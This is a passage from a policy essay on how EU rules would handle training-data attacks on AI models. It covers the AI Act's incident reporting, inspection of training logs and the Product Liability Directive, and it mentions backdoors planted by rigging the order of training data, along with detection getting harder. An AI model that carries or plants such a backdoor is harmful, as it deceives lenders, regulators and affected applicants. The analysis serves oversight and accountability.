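Reporting duties extend easily to new techniques because they depend on the harm, not the method. Article 73 of the Act generally gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. Serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a credit model could qualify.

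The reporting duty is weak because a provider may never discover why its model went wrong. It might report that the model was unfair to women, and the regulator still wouldn't learn that someone had rigged the order of the training data. The duty also doesn't cover near misses. If a lender caught an intruder in its training code before the model went on sale, it would have no serious incident to report, and other lenders would learn nothing from the intrusion.

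#### Inspection

Inspection is the most direct answer to Doctorow's complaint, but it depends on other remedies to create the records that regulators would inspect. It also needs regulators who can read training code. A regulator could hire outside experts to replay a training run, but it would have to protect the provider's trade secrets and any personal data in the training set.

Software could achieve some of this without a new law. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* cites Lawrence Lessig's argument that a technology's design regulates behaviour too. If the most popular training libraries saved a log of the batches by default, most developers would have one without deciding to keep it. An attacker could switch the log off, but a missing log would then be suspicious.

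#### Liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. Someone injured by a car that misread a stop sign could claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. A rejected loan applicant couldn't use the directive, because it covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not a missed loan.

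Courts can require a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. But a manufacturer has to disclose only the evidence it has, so one that never recorded the order of its training data would have nothing to hand over. Unless another law requires these records, liability could even encourage a company not to keep them.

Manufacturers can also escape liability in many countries by showing that scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. Rapid research makes this harder to show. The ordering paper has been public since April 2021, and a court would probably treat an accessible paper as part of scientific knowledge well before defences against the attack it describes became "generally acknowledged" good practice. A manufacturer would therefore struggle to argue that nobody knew about the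 attack. It could more plausibly argue that nobody could have found the particular backdoor, and that argument becomes stronger as backdoors become harder to detect.
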